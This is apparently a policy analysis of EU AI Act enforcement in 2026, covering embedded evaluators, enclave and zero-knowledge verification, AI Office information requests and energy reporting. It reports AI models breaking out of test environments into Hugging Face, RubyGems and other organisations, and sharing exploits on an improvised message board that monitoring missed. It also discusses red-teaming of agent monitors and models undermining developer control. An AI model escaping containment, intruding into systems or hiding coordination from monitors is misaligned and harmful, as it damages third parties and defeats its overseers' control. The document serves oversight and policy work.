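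Such scores could be useful even without legal force. A company that hired a low-scoring evaluator could expect questions from the Office, and it would struggle to claim that it couldn't find a suitable one if several high-scoring evaluators were available.

The Code doesn't say that evaluators have to work inside the company. That is the idea of embedded evaluation, in which they get employee-like access to a provider's models, systems, staff and documents over a long period. On 27 November 2026 the Office invited proposals for an online workshop on the subject in January 2027. The European Commission lists the questions it wants to discuss:

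- **Qualification:** how to credit work that evaluators did under confidentiality agreements, and whether a body such as the AI Office should grade them publicly.
- **Access:** whether evaluators should see internal-only models, training data, logs and incident records, and who settles disputes about scope.
- **Duration:** whether they should stay continuously, come for a fixed term or return periodically.
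- **Publication:** what evaluators may publish, and on what grounds and for how long a provider may delay or redact it.

The workshop is about the "state of the art", which matters legally because Article 55 requires state-of-the-art evaluation. If embedding becomes normal at the leading companies, the Office could argue that a company that refuses it doesn't meet this requirement, though the Office hasn't said so yet.

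### What evaluators have found from inside

The first embedded assessment at a leading AI company took place in March 2026, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026), a paper from the research organisation GovAI. The nonprofit evaluator METR sent one person to Anthropic for three weeks to attack part of the system that monitors the company's own AI agents. That person found several weaknesses that Anthropic hadn't known about, and the company fixed one within 24 hours. METR called another "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. This finding is good evidence for embedding, because a tester who could only send prompts to the model would have had almost no chance of making it. METR's account doesn't mention any test of what happens after the monitor raises an alarm.

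The next assessment followed the break-in at Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI in July and August, though they had planned to spend two. They analysed about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries. This was far too much for a small team to read, so they gave much of the work to AI agents, which were often unreliable and cost roughly $400,000 to run. METR and Redwood concluded that one of the models' main motivations was to work out how the program scoring them was built. OpenAI gave them more transcripts when they asked, but they couldn't query the model involved or look directly at the infrastructure data. They could therefore explain much of the models' behaviour, but were poorly placed to check whether OpenAI's account of its own systems was complete.

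In September the chief executives of both companies promised evaluators employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started to receive it. The team's six members have company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

In November, OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as outside assessors (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months. They are studying whether models try to undermine the company's control over them and whether training rewards this (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, to review some of OpenAI's internal tests for problems such as deception.

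Not all of these pilots provide the access that was promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access "is not comparable to" an employee's, although it includes the models' raw reasoning and at least one internal-only model. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the programme much more restrictive than what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said he would grant.

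### Three proposals for doing it properly

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, published an open letter in September 2026. More than 100 people have signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. GovAI's paper and Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) appeared the same month. The Commission cites all three in its call, so they will probably shape the January workshop.

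| Question | AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) | Charnock and colleagues | Apollo Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| What should evaluators examine? | Models, serious incidents, and how the company trains, deploys and safeguards its models | At first, the company's own use of AI: monitoring of agents, limits on what agents can do, and alignment | Whether models might covertly work against their developers |
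| How should they work? | Several organisations with different expertise, which report where they disagree | Continuous presence, with extra investigations after incidents | By trying to verify or falsify the company's safety claims |
| What access should they get? | That of highly privileged employees, except to customers' data | That of internal risk assessors or senior alignment researchers, with reasons for any refusal | That of employees |
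| What should they publish? | Findings and evidence, after time-limited redaction | A detailed report at least every quarter, after narrow redaction | Public reports |

The three agree on most things and differ mainly on where an evaluator should start. Apollo's method, which starts with the company's claims, suits a regulator because a Model Report is full of claims the company has already made to the Office. But a company can avoid scrutiny of a subject by making no claim about it. Charnock and colleagues want embedded evaluators to find problems nobody had thought of, so they think companies should grant access to relevant information by default. An evaluator could sensibly do both, testing the company's claims first and then using the remaining time to look for other problems.

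Charnock and colleagues prefer a continuous presence because companies change their models and monitoring so often that a finding can soon be out of date. Another problem with ad hoc reviews is that a company may agree to one only when it expects a good result.

For the AI Office, the most important question is who receives serious findings. Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators report first to a named senior employee and then, if necessary, to the board. They would eventually like a government body to be the last resort, but think this will be hard to arrange while companies take part voluntarily. The Forum asks for direct communication with boards and "other privileged oversight bodies" but doesn't name regulators.

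The Office can partly fill this gap itself. Article 91 lets it demand documents from a provider, including an evaluator's unredacted report if the provider has a copy. For example, OpenAI will see Transluce's report before publication, so the Office could ask OpenAI for it without an agreement with Transluce.

### Who chooses the evaluator?

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it isn't independent of Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest.

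In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) extends the criticism to the whole field. Many of the Forum's twelve members draw on the same charitable funders, and people move between those funders, the evaluators and the AI companies. The Forum has an independence standard, AEF-1, but in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. An evaluator could therefore negotiate a job with a company while assessing it. Bak-Coleman also argues that no such standard can deal with an evaluator's fear that the company won't invite it back.

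Close ties don't prove that anyone softened a finding, and METR published weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring that a more deferential evaluator might have left out. The point about future invitations is harder to answer. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and workspace. But OpenAI approves each member of Transluce's team and decides on any request for more access, and the two plan a fuller assessment in early 2027. An evaluator that takes no payment from a company can still risk losing access if it displeases that company. The AI Office's scores will reflect this risk only if control over access counts as a form of influence.

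Anthropic's arrangement with the consultancy Accenture raises the question of whether financial ties could compromise an evaluator's independence. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for embedded evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Accenture is probably too big to depend on one AI company, but it also helps businesses deploy AI, so it may have other reasons to stay on good terms with Anthropic. The Forum's conditions would exclude an evaluator that does other "significant commercial business" with the company it assesses.

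There would be fewer conflicts of interest if companies paid into a common fund and someone else chose the evaluators. Anthropic accepts that there is no settled system for funding evaluators. The Forum asks for funding that continues even when the findings are unflattering, but doesn't say who should provide it. Under Article 92, the Commission can already choose its own experts for an evaluation, which avoids such conflicts, but only during that evaluation.

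### Too few people, too many secrets

METR has taken part at both companies, twice at each. This has given it experience that hardly anyone else has, but a blind spot at METR could also weaken the oversight of two leading developers. Attempts to make evaluators more independent would shrink the pool further. Rotation requires spare teams, and a ban on joining an AI company soon after assessing it makes the job less attractive to people whom those companies would pay very well. Charnock and colleagues consider it impractical to exclude everyone with past ties to a developer, and they instead rely mostly on disclosure. That seems right for now, though it means accepting some of the conflicts that Bak-Coleman describes.

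More access doesn't help an evaluator who can't interpret what they see. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, has said that expertise and repeatable tests matter too.

The risk to trade secrets looks more manageable. Evaluators can work on company laptops in supervised rooms and leave their notes behind. European Central Bank inspectors work in a lockable room at the bank they are inspecting, with read-only access to its systems, and international nuclear inspectors keep to agreed "strategic points" within a facility. Working on site can be safer than remote testing because nobody has to send login credentials for a sensitive system over the internet. Evaluators will still overhear things, but an evaluator who must wait before joining a competitor could be a smaller risk than the company's own engineers, who may be free to leave for one.

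Companies may worry more about legal exposure than about espionage. A US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a report that a security consultant had written about its data breach. Anything an embedded evaluator writes down could likewise end up in a lawsuit or with a regulator. The AI Office benefits from such records, but the risk of disclosure gives companies a reason to keep written findings short.

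### Who decides what gets out?

In the investigation at OpenAI, the company could redact any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the work. Transluce controls its own text, but OpenAI can ask it to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Apollo has the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, and Transluce can disclose whether redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions, so readers will at least know when something important is missing.

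OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). This is reasonable for security holes, and security researchers routinely give software companies time to fix them. But the delay needs a deadline, or the company can hold up an embarrassing report by leaving the repair unfinished.

The most damaging restriction is that Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release. The break-in at Hugging Face happened during internal testing. Transluce may therefore learn most about models whose results it can't publish. The full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's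 board, which can question management but can't replace a regulator.

The AI Office can read a report in confidence, so it can do its work without the report being published. Redaction matters more to researchers and legislators who want to know whether the Office is doing its job.

### How far does the comparison with auditors go?

Companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, and investors still rely on the results to some extent. This works because the law provides much of what embedded evaluators have to negotiate. It requires the audit, so a company can't cancel it. Public bodies register auditors and inspect their work. In the United States, an audit firm must describe in writing each year any relationship that might affect its independence, and senior audit staff must wait a year before taking a senior financial job at a client. EU law limits how long a listed company can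 keep the same auditor and requires the auditor to report serious breaches to the company's supervisor. A similar duty to report to the Office would make AI evaluators much more useful to it as observers inside the company.

Other parts of auditing would be harder to copy. Accounting standards define what correct accounts look like, but no comparable standard exists for a safe model. Auditors can check a company's cash balance with its bank, whereas an evaluator who doubts an internal test result can rarely check it with anyone outside. Accounts also describe a year that is over, while a company may change its model soon after it is evaluated. And audits can fail even with that legal support. Wirecard's auditors approved the German payments company's accounts for years before €1.9 billion turned out to be missing in 2020.

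Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors. The comparison makes evaluators seem more independent than they are, because bank supervisors work for the state. US examiners are permanently on site at banks with more than $500 billion in assets, and at least two government inspectors work at every American nuclear plant. The companies can't choose or remove them. The AI Office could hardly copy this with about 40 people in its safety unit, even if it had the legal power.

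### Answering a question without showing the model

Suppose the AI Office has a set of secret questions about biological weapons and wants to know how a model scores on them. The provider won't hand over the model's weights, and the Office won't hand over the questions, because the provider could train the model to pass. A secure enclave, a protected area inside a computer chip, lets them run the test anyway:

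1. The two sides agree on a short program that puts the questions to the model and reports only the score.
2. The chip loads the program into the enclave. It encrypts the enclave's memory so that even the owner of the computer can't read it.
3. The chip calculates a fingerprint of the program, a short number that changes if anyone alters a single character. It signs the fingerprint with a key that the manufacturer built in. This signed statement is called an attestation.
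4. Each side checks the signature and the fingerprint, then sends its secret to the enclave in encrypted form.
5. The program runs the test, releases the score and erases everything else.

The result shows that a particular model got a particular score from a particular program, but not that customers use the same model. Attested hardware could help check this. If the servers that answer customers sign a fingerprint of the weights they have loaded, the Office can compare it with the fingerprint from the test. Unlike the statistical tests for swapped models, this would catch even a small change to the weights. But the provider could still send some customers to servers that don't sign fingerprints, unless every answer came with its own attestation.

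Running a large language model inside an enclave on Nvidia's H100 chips typically slows it by less than 10%. The largest models need many chips at once, so the connections between chips also need protection. Nvidia added this in its next generation of chips.

The bigger problem is that enclaves are weakest against whoever has physical possession of the machine, usually the provider in this case. In October 2025, security researchers showed that equipment costing less than $1,000, attached to a server's memory, could extract secret keys from current Intel and AMD enclaves. With Intel's keys, they could forge attestations. An enclave on the provider's premises therefore needs seals, cameras or a trusted person in the room. A neutral data centre would be better, if the provider agreed to send its encrypted weights there.

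A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics, so nobody has to trust a chip. The provider first publishes a fingerprint of the model's weights, which commits it to that version. It then runs the model on a question and writes out the calculation as a huge set of equations that hold only if every step is correct. Checking every equation would reveal the weights and take too long, so the proof system encodes the equations as polynomials and tests those at a random point.

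This works because two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points. If the system picks the point at random from p possible values,

chance of missing a false calculation ≤ d ÷ p.

With d at about a trillion (2^40) and p at 2^254, a common choice, the chance is at most 1 in 2^214, which is negligible. Further encryption hides the weights. The Office gets a small file that it can check in seconds to confirm that the committed model gave that answer.

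Producing the proof takes a lot of computing time. In 2024, a system called zkLLM needed just under 15 minutes on one graphics chip to prove a single run of a model with 13 billion parameters. If the time grows in proportion to the model's size, a run that uses a trillion parameters would take about 19 hours on similar hardware, and a test with 3,000 questions would take more than six years on one machine. Newer systems are faster but probably still can't handle AI agent tasks with thousands of steps. The method also requires whole-number arithmetic, so the proof covers a slightly rounded version of the model.

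Spot checks would require fewer proofs. The provider could commit to all 3,000 answers, and the Office would then pick 60 at random and ask for proofs of those. If 5% of the answers were false, the chance of missing them all would be 0.95^60, or just under 5%. Sixty machines could produce the proofs within a day, which is practical for an important test but hardly for routine supervision.

Public bodies have little experience with enclave evaluations. OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, tried one with the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic. The trial showed that the procedure works, but no real secrets were at risk because it used GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, and public biology questions. The AI Office's workshop in January covers only human evaluators.

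For a fixed test, an enclave could be the kind of secure computing environment that BSA prefers to handing over weights. But enclaves and proofs only work for checks agreed on in advance. METR found the gaps in Anthropic's monitoring by learning how the company's systems fitted together, and no agreed program would have tested for them. Evaluators inside the company can also check that the fingerprint a provider commits to belongs to the model its own staff and customers are using, which can't be verified mathematically.

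## What did the first months of enforcement show?

Between 2 August and 6 December 2026, the Commission publicly used only one formal power on model providers, the request for information. It announced no model evaluations, proceedings, corrective measures or fines. The period was still a hard test of supervision from outside, because models being tested at several companies had broken into other organisations' computers and those companies held most of the evidence.

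### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first information requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers. They went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, as Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. The Commission hasn't published the list.

All of these companies had to explain how they comply with EU copyright law. In an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Commissioner Virkkunen said the Commission had chosen to write to developers that hadn't published a summary of their training data or hadn't answered its informal questions about copyright.

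Some makers of the most advanced models also got questions about safety:

- **Security:** how they protect the model and its physical infrastructure, so that neither people nor an AI can steal it.
- **External evaluation:** how much access outside evaluators get, and what the company does with safety recommendations from outside.
- **Monitoring:** how the company watches what people do with a model after release.

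In October, Virkkunen added that the security questions covered whether models run in environments they can't break out of (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*).

Not every leading company received a request in August. Virkkunen said the Commission had already been in close dialogue with some of them, and Cornelißen reports that the requests went mainly to firms without such informal contact. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the recipients, but the Commission didn't confirm this. Saving formal letters for companies that ignore informal ones makes sense, but if OpenAI and Anthropic were left out, the two companies at the centre of the summer's incidents spent August and September answering questions informally, with no automatic fine for a misleading answer.

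The letters were also fairly mild. Euractiv reports that a company that doesn't answer risks a fine only after the Commission sends a second request. Article 101 doesn't require a second request, so the Commission seems to have chosen to add this step, which would explain the title "Simple request for information".

The copyright questions may have had the clearest effect so far, as the Dublin lab has found many more training-data summaries since August. Anyone can check whether a summary exists, but the answers about security are confidential, and even the Office has little to compare them with.

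### Who told the Commission about the break-ins?

The two OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July were GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use, and an unreleased model. Anthropic then found that its models had gained access to three outside organisations during tests that were supposed to be cut off from the internet.

Brando Benifei complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face case from a company blog post, but this conflicts with the Commission's account. According to TechTimes' *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies* (2026), a Commission official told reporters on 31 July that both companies had informed it of the incidents "bilaterally before they become public". *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) also says that OpenAI disclosed the incident to the AI Office. The Commission probably did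 get private notice, since the official was better placed to know than Benifei.

OpenAI may not have given the Commission much notice. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) reports that Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and that OpenAI named its own models on 21 July. Hugging Face had already gone to law enforcement by 16 July, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The Commission hasn't said when OpenAI contacted it, and the official's statement would be true even if OpenAI had called the Commission an hour before publishing its post.

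Two more OpenAI incidents came to light in September. One involved RubyGems, which distributes software packages for the Ruby programming language, and the other involved DseWiki, a wiki in Graz that OpenAI's agents had used as a message board.

| Incident | How the public found out | Did the company tell the Commission? |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | Hugging Face on 16 July, then OpenAI on 21 July | Yes, before the public knew that OpenAI's models were responsible, according to a Commission official |
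| Three organisations (Anthropic) | Anthropic on 31 July | Yes, before publication, according to the same official |
| DseWiki (OpenAI) | OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September | Yes, but the Commission won't say when |
| RubyGems (OpenAI) | Outside researchers on 11 September, about four months after the attack | No |

The last row is the most worrying. Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that the Commission acknowledged OpenAI had filed no report on RubyGems. Neither the company nor the regulator first revealed the attack. In the DseWiki case, Cornelißen cites a report that OpenAI's leadership had known about the incident for weeks before the company confirmed it, so the missing date matters.

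The companies were also slow to notice some of this. Prompted by OpenAI's news, Anthropic began looking on 23 July and reviewed 141,006 test runs. It found six in which a model had reached real systems, the earliest from April. At OpenAI, models had been sharing working exploits on a message board they had improvised inside the company's systems. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters summarises a talk in which OpenAI staff said the monitoring system did not detect this. The staff discovered the board about two months later, through an unrelated outage.

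The Code's reporting deadlines start only when a company becomes aware of an incident. A company that monitors poorly therefore has fewer incidents to report, and its record with the EU regulator may look better than that of a company that searches carefully.

### Formal questions for OpenAI and Anthropic

Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as relayed by Constantin. The German news agency dpa had reported on 9 October, in *KI-Angriffe* (2026), that the Commission was demanding information from both companies. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reports that the Commission wanted more detail on the break-ins and on whether they had affected organisations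 in the EU.

Formal requests also bring the Office closer to examining a model, since inadequate answers would justify a demand for access.

Also on 9 October, the scientific panel held its special meeting on models escaping control. According to the European Commission, the panel also discussed recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors, and "monitorability", meaning how well people can follow what a model is doing. To do this, developers currently rely heavily on reading the reasoning a model writes as it works.

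In November the Commission asked both companies for more. Uuk summarises a report by the news outlet Rapporteur that lists the questions:

- How many incidents were there?
- Where was the EU affected?
- How has the company changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices?
- What does it know about reports that new frontier models are technically harder to monitor?

The first two questions are rather basic for a case then four months old. Either the earlier answers hadn't settled them, or the Commission suspected there were incidents it hadn't heard about, which would be reasonable after RubyGems.

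The panel probably influenced the question about monitoring, since its members had contributed questions after their October meeting. This question is the most useful of the four because it concerns whether a company would notice the next incident. Küsters points out that the models in the Hugging Face case weren't mainly hiding what they did, and that they seem to have recognised in some of their written reasoning that the actions were illegitimate. The difficulty was finding those passages among millions of others.

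Suppose a monitor reads a million records of model activity, ten of which show a break-out. If it catches all ten but also flags one innocent record in a thousand, it raises about 1,000 false alarms, and only about one alarm in a hundred is real. Staff would soon stop taking the alarms seriously. The Office therefore needs to know how many alarms a company's monitor raises and what happens to them, as well as whether the company reads its models' reasoning.

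### Does the Act cover a model that is still under test?

Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it reaches the market or goes into service. OpenAI and Anthropic were testing models when the break-ins happened. If the exemption applies, they may have had no duty under the Act to prevent or report the incidents.

Küsters makes the best case for this reading. The duties in Article 55 fall on providers of models that are on the market, but the model that got out was unreleased and the evaluation was internal. That leaves no clear channel for reporting such an incident to the AI Office, which Küsters regards as a serious gap in the law because the most demanding tests take place before release. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model also helps the companies, since, as Huxiu's commentary explains, it excludes models used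 for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. On that view, the chapter didn't cover OpenAI's unreleased model at all. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation", built around the moment a product goes on the market.

I'd expect the best reply to start with GPT-5.6 Sol.

European customers could already use the model, as the European DIGITAL SME Alliance points out, so OpenAI had duties for it, including assessing the risks it poses and reporting serious incidents. The exemption covers work done before a model's release, so it doesn't apply when a company runs a released model in a laboratory. Bastians and Herbosch conclude that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Their view has some influence in Brussels because Herbosch sits on the scientific panel.

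The unreleased model is a harder and more important case. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) quotes OpenAI's technical report, according to which an internal-only research model had "the broadest confirmed role in the incident". The Commission told Soares that the duties apply from the start of a model's main pre-training run until its retirement. That works for a model that eventually goes on sale, but it is harder to see how it works for one that nobody ever places on the market.

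The Commission has another argument for such models. It told MLex (2026) that internal use "might" count as placing a model on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. A recital of the Act partly supports this. It exempts a company's own model if the company uses it only for internal processes that aren't essential to serving customers, and if the use doesn't affect people's rights. A model that helps to write the code of a commercial product could well fall outside that exemption. But running a model through a security test isn't obviously "use" in this sense.

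*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a memorandum for Apollo Research, considers both sides of this question. Apollo Research reads the exemption in Article 2(8) as covering only the time before any deployment, internal or external. On this reading, a model that staff already use every day would have lost the exemption. Training and experiments before deployment would remain outside the Act, which is hard to reconcile with the Commission's statement about pre-training. Apollo accepts that the position is less certain for models than for finished AI systems.

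Another possible way around the exemption is that it doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. Uuk told MLex that the Act can't be read as creating a "regulatory black hole" once an experimental agent starts operating in the real world. This argument is appealing as policy but weaker as a reading of the text, because the Act defines real-world testing as a deliberate trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, and nobody intended these models to attack Hugging Face.

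On balance, the Commission would have a much stronger case about released models than about the internal model. Bloomberg's sources seem to take a similar view. According to Stanciuc, they said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, which would make the case about how the company managed its risks rather than what the unreleased model did. Anthropic's incidents might also support a case about released models, since they involved Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 as well as an internal research model, though it would matter whether each was on the market at the time of the test.

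The timing of the Hugging Face, RubyGems and Anthropic incidents, which all took place before 2 August 2026, could also complicate enforcement. TechTimes maintains that the Commission can enforce the duties back to August 2025, when they began to apply. That argument is weaker for fines, because Article 101 applied only from August 2026 and EU law restricts retroactive penalties. The Commission could avoid the problem by showing that a breach, such as an inadequate risk assessment, continued after 2 August 2026.

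Harshvardhan Pandit of the AI Accountability Lab suggested to Soares that regulators check whether companies are keeping their promises under the Code of Practice. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic have both committed to reassess risks after serious incidents. This is a sensible place to start, but a company could still raise the exemption, because the Code describes how to meet the duties in the Act.

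Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that a case-by-case approach "is not enough for legal certainty". He thinks the Act needs updating if the exemption covers models that break out of their tests. The Commission would find it awkward to ask for an amendment, because it has insisted that it already has "everything in place". The Court of Justice may have to decide the question, probably years from now.

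Both companies have so far replied to the Commission's requests for information despite the dispute, but that could change. A request has to serve the Commission's tasks under the Act, so a company that considered its internal models exempt could refuse to answer questions about them.

### Where the cases stand

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. According to Stanciuc, a spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. If that is accurate, the Office hadn't yet used its power to evaluate either company's models.

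By 10 September another EU body, the cybersecurity agency ENISA, had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and was testing both, according to Cornelißen. ENISA can't enforce the AI Act against providers, so this access presumably depended on the companies' cooperation. What the AI Office has learned from the tests isn't public.

An investigation that opened in December or January would not be especially late, since the Commission also took several months to open its first case under the Digital Services Act. But the AI Office had already spent a year in informal dialogue with providers, and the incidents gave it an obvious first subject to investigate. The Commission has spoken more forcefully than it has acted. In September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order".

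### Can the Office check the answers?

In their November open letter to the European Council, which brings together the EU's heads of state and government, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain asked the EU to verify providers' claims. Two members of the European Parliament, Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper, joined them. According to Uuk, the letter also calls on the EU to follow up the information requests with the Commission's full range of powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market, and to support the international Technology Stability Board proposed by Canada.

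The call for verification seems the most important of these, because without it tougher measures would rest on facts the companies supplied. Verification would also take a lot of work. For example, the Commission asked about the number of incidents, and Anthropic found six bad runs among 141,006. If the Office checked a similar claim by reading 3,000 random runs, it would have only about a 12% chance of seeing at least one of the six. For a 95% chance, it would need to read about 55,000.

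A team of 40 people can't do that by hand, and the AI agents that METR and Redwood Research used for similar work at OpenAI were expensive and often unreliable. The Office could narrow the search by starting with runs in which a test machine connected to an outside address, if the company kept network logs and handed over all of them.

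## What must providers report about training energy?

The AI Act requires providers to report only a single figure for the energy used to train a model. They may estimate it and don't have to publish it, and EU law doesn't yet prescribe a method for calculating it. The requirement is this limited even though energy ought to be easier to supervise than safety, since the electricity used is a physical quantity and somebody pays for it.

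### The duty

Annex XI to the Act lists what a provider's technical documentation must contain, including the "known or estimated energy consumption of the model". A provider that doesn't know the figure may base it on "information about computational resources used".

The annex doesn't specify a unit, a level of precision or which activities count. The choice of activities can change the reported figure noticeably, even for a small model. *AI, Climate, and Regulation* (Ebert, Alder and colleagues, 2024) cites measurements for Bloomz-7B, an open model with about seven billion parameters. Training took 51,686 kilowatt-hours and fine-tuning another 7,571, so its developer could honestly report 52 megawatt-hours (MWh) without fine-tuning or 59 with it. Including failed runs and small experiments could widen the range. The Commission leaves failed experiments out of its compute count, but that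 rule wasn't written for energy.

Every provider of a general-purpose model must record the figure, unless its model is open-source and carries no systemic risk. Ebert and colleagues object to this exemption because publishing a model's parameters reveals nothing about the electricity used to produce them. White & Case's *Energy efficiency requirements under the EU AI Act* notes that businesses that only use someone else's model have no such duty. Cloud companies and data-centre operators do not have it either, although they often own the electricity meters.

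The provider keeps its training energy figure in its own files until the AI Office or a national authority asks for it. According to White & Case, the Office can ask without notice. Energy wasn't among the subjects the Commission named for its first formal requests, so the Office may not have seen many of these figures yet.

Articles 53(7) and 78 require an authority that receives the energy figure to treat the documentation as confidential, but they don't stop the provider from publishing the figure.

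A provider that leaves energy out of its documentation breaches Article 53 and risks a fine. But the annex requires the items it lists "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model". A small company could argue that this allows a rougher estimate. It would be harder to argue that this allows no estimate at all, because the same sentence requires "at least" the listed items.

### What the Code's form adds

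The Model Documentation Form in the Code of Practice makes the duty more precise for signatories. Its section on energy consumption covers four things:

- **Training energy:** the measured or estimated amount, in megawatt-hours, to at least two significant figures.
- **Method:** how the provider measured or estimated the amount, for as long as the Commission hasn't prescribed a method.
- **Missing information:** if the provider can't make an estimate because a supplier of computing or hardware hasn't given it critical information, it may enter "N/A" and state what kind of information it lacks.
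- **Use after training:** the amount of computation, in FLOP, that the model needs for a benchmark task, with a description of the task and the hardware.

Reporting training energy to two significant figures is a reasonable standard, but it can make a figure look more accurate than it is. A provider that reports "52 MWh" may have read a meter or multiplied two rough estimates. The description of the method is therefore at least as important to the Office as the number. The Office would also need it to compare different companies' figures.

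Providers don't have to state on the form how much energy a model consumes in use. Computation is easier to report because it depends mostly on the model, while energy also depends on the chips and the data centre. An official therefore can't work out the energy from the amount of computation alone. Suppose a model needs 2 × 10^14 FLOP to write a long answer. On hardware that performs 5 × 10^11 operations per joule, the answer takes 400 joules, or about 0.11 watt-hours. On hardware a fifth as efficient, it takes about 0.56 watt-hours.

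### The "N/A" dispute

Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, objected to the "N/A" option within weeks of the Code's publication. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU lawmaker slams AI Act’s code of practice over energy consumption 'loophole'* that he thought the option violated the Act and urged the Commission to fix it when assessing whether the Code was adequate. The Commission approved the Code days later with the option still in it.

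Lagodinsky's legal argument is strong. When measurements are missing, the Act allows an estimate based on computing resources, and it has no further exemption for providers that find even this difficult. Providers must document their training compute anyway, under the item just before energy in Annex XI.

Most providers that rent computing power should be able to produce at least a rough figure, which is far more informative than "N/A". Ebert and colleagues note that a provider can estimate its energy use if it knows which chips it used and for how many hours, both of which normally appear on the bill. A company that rented 1,000 chips rated at 700 watts for 30 days knows that the chips used no more than 504 MWh. That figure leaves out cooling and the rest of the servers.

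In the Code's defence, an estimate "may" be based on computing resources under the Act, and a provider can't document information it can't obtain. Some companies buy training as a managed service and may not know what hardware it ran on, and the Act gives them no right to demand the data from their supplier. This can be fixed by legislation, as in Germany, where the law requires data-centre operators to tell customers every year how much energy is attributable to them.

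The exemption may therefore apply to very few providers. That would make it less harmful than Lagodinsky fears, but would also weaken the case for offering it to every signatory. The Office could limit abuse by asking any provider that enters "N/A" to show that it asked its supplier for the information and what the supplier replied.

The Code can't change the law, so a signatory that enters "N/A" could still breach Article 53. But it would be awkward for the Commission to fine a company for filling in the form as instructed.

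### The Ombudswoman's inquiry

In a complaint to the European Ombudsman, which investigates maladministration by EU institutions, Lagodinsky argued that the exemption violated the Act's binding text and made the transparency duty unenforceable. Bertuzzi (2025) reported the complaint on 30 October 2025 in *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act's energy disclosure application*.

By then, Lagodinsky had asked the Commission to amend the Code. The Commission replied that it could decide only whether the Code as a whole was adequate, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*.

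This answer has some merit. Independent experts drafted the Code and companies signed that particular text, so the Commission can't simply rewrite it. But under Article 56 of the Act, the Commission and the AI Board are to assess whether a code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55, and they could hardly do that without looking at each duty. Under the same article, the AI Office is to encourage the review and adaptation of codes, so the Commission could at least have asked for a correction.

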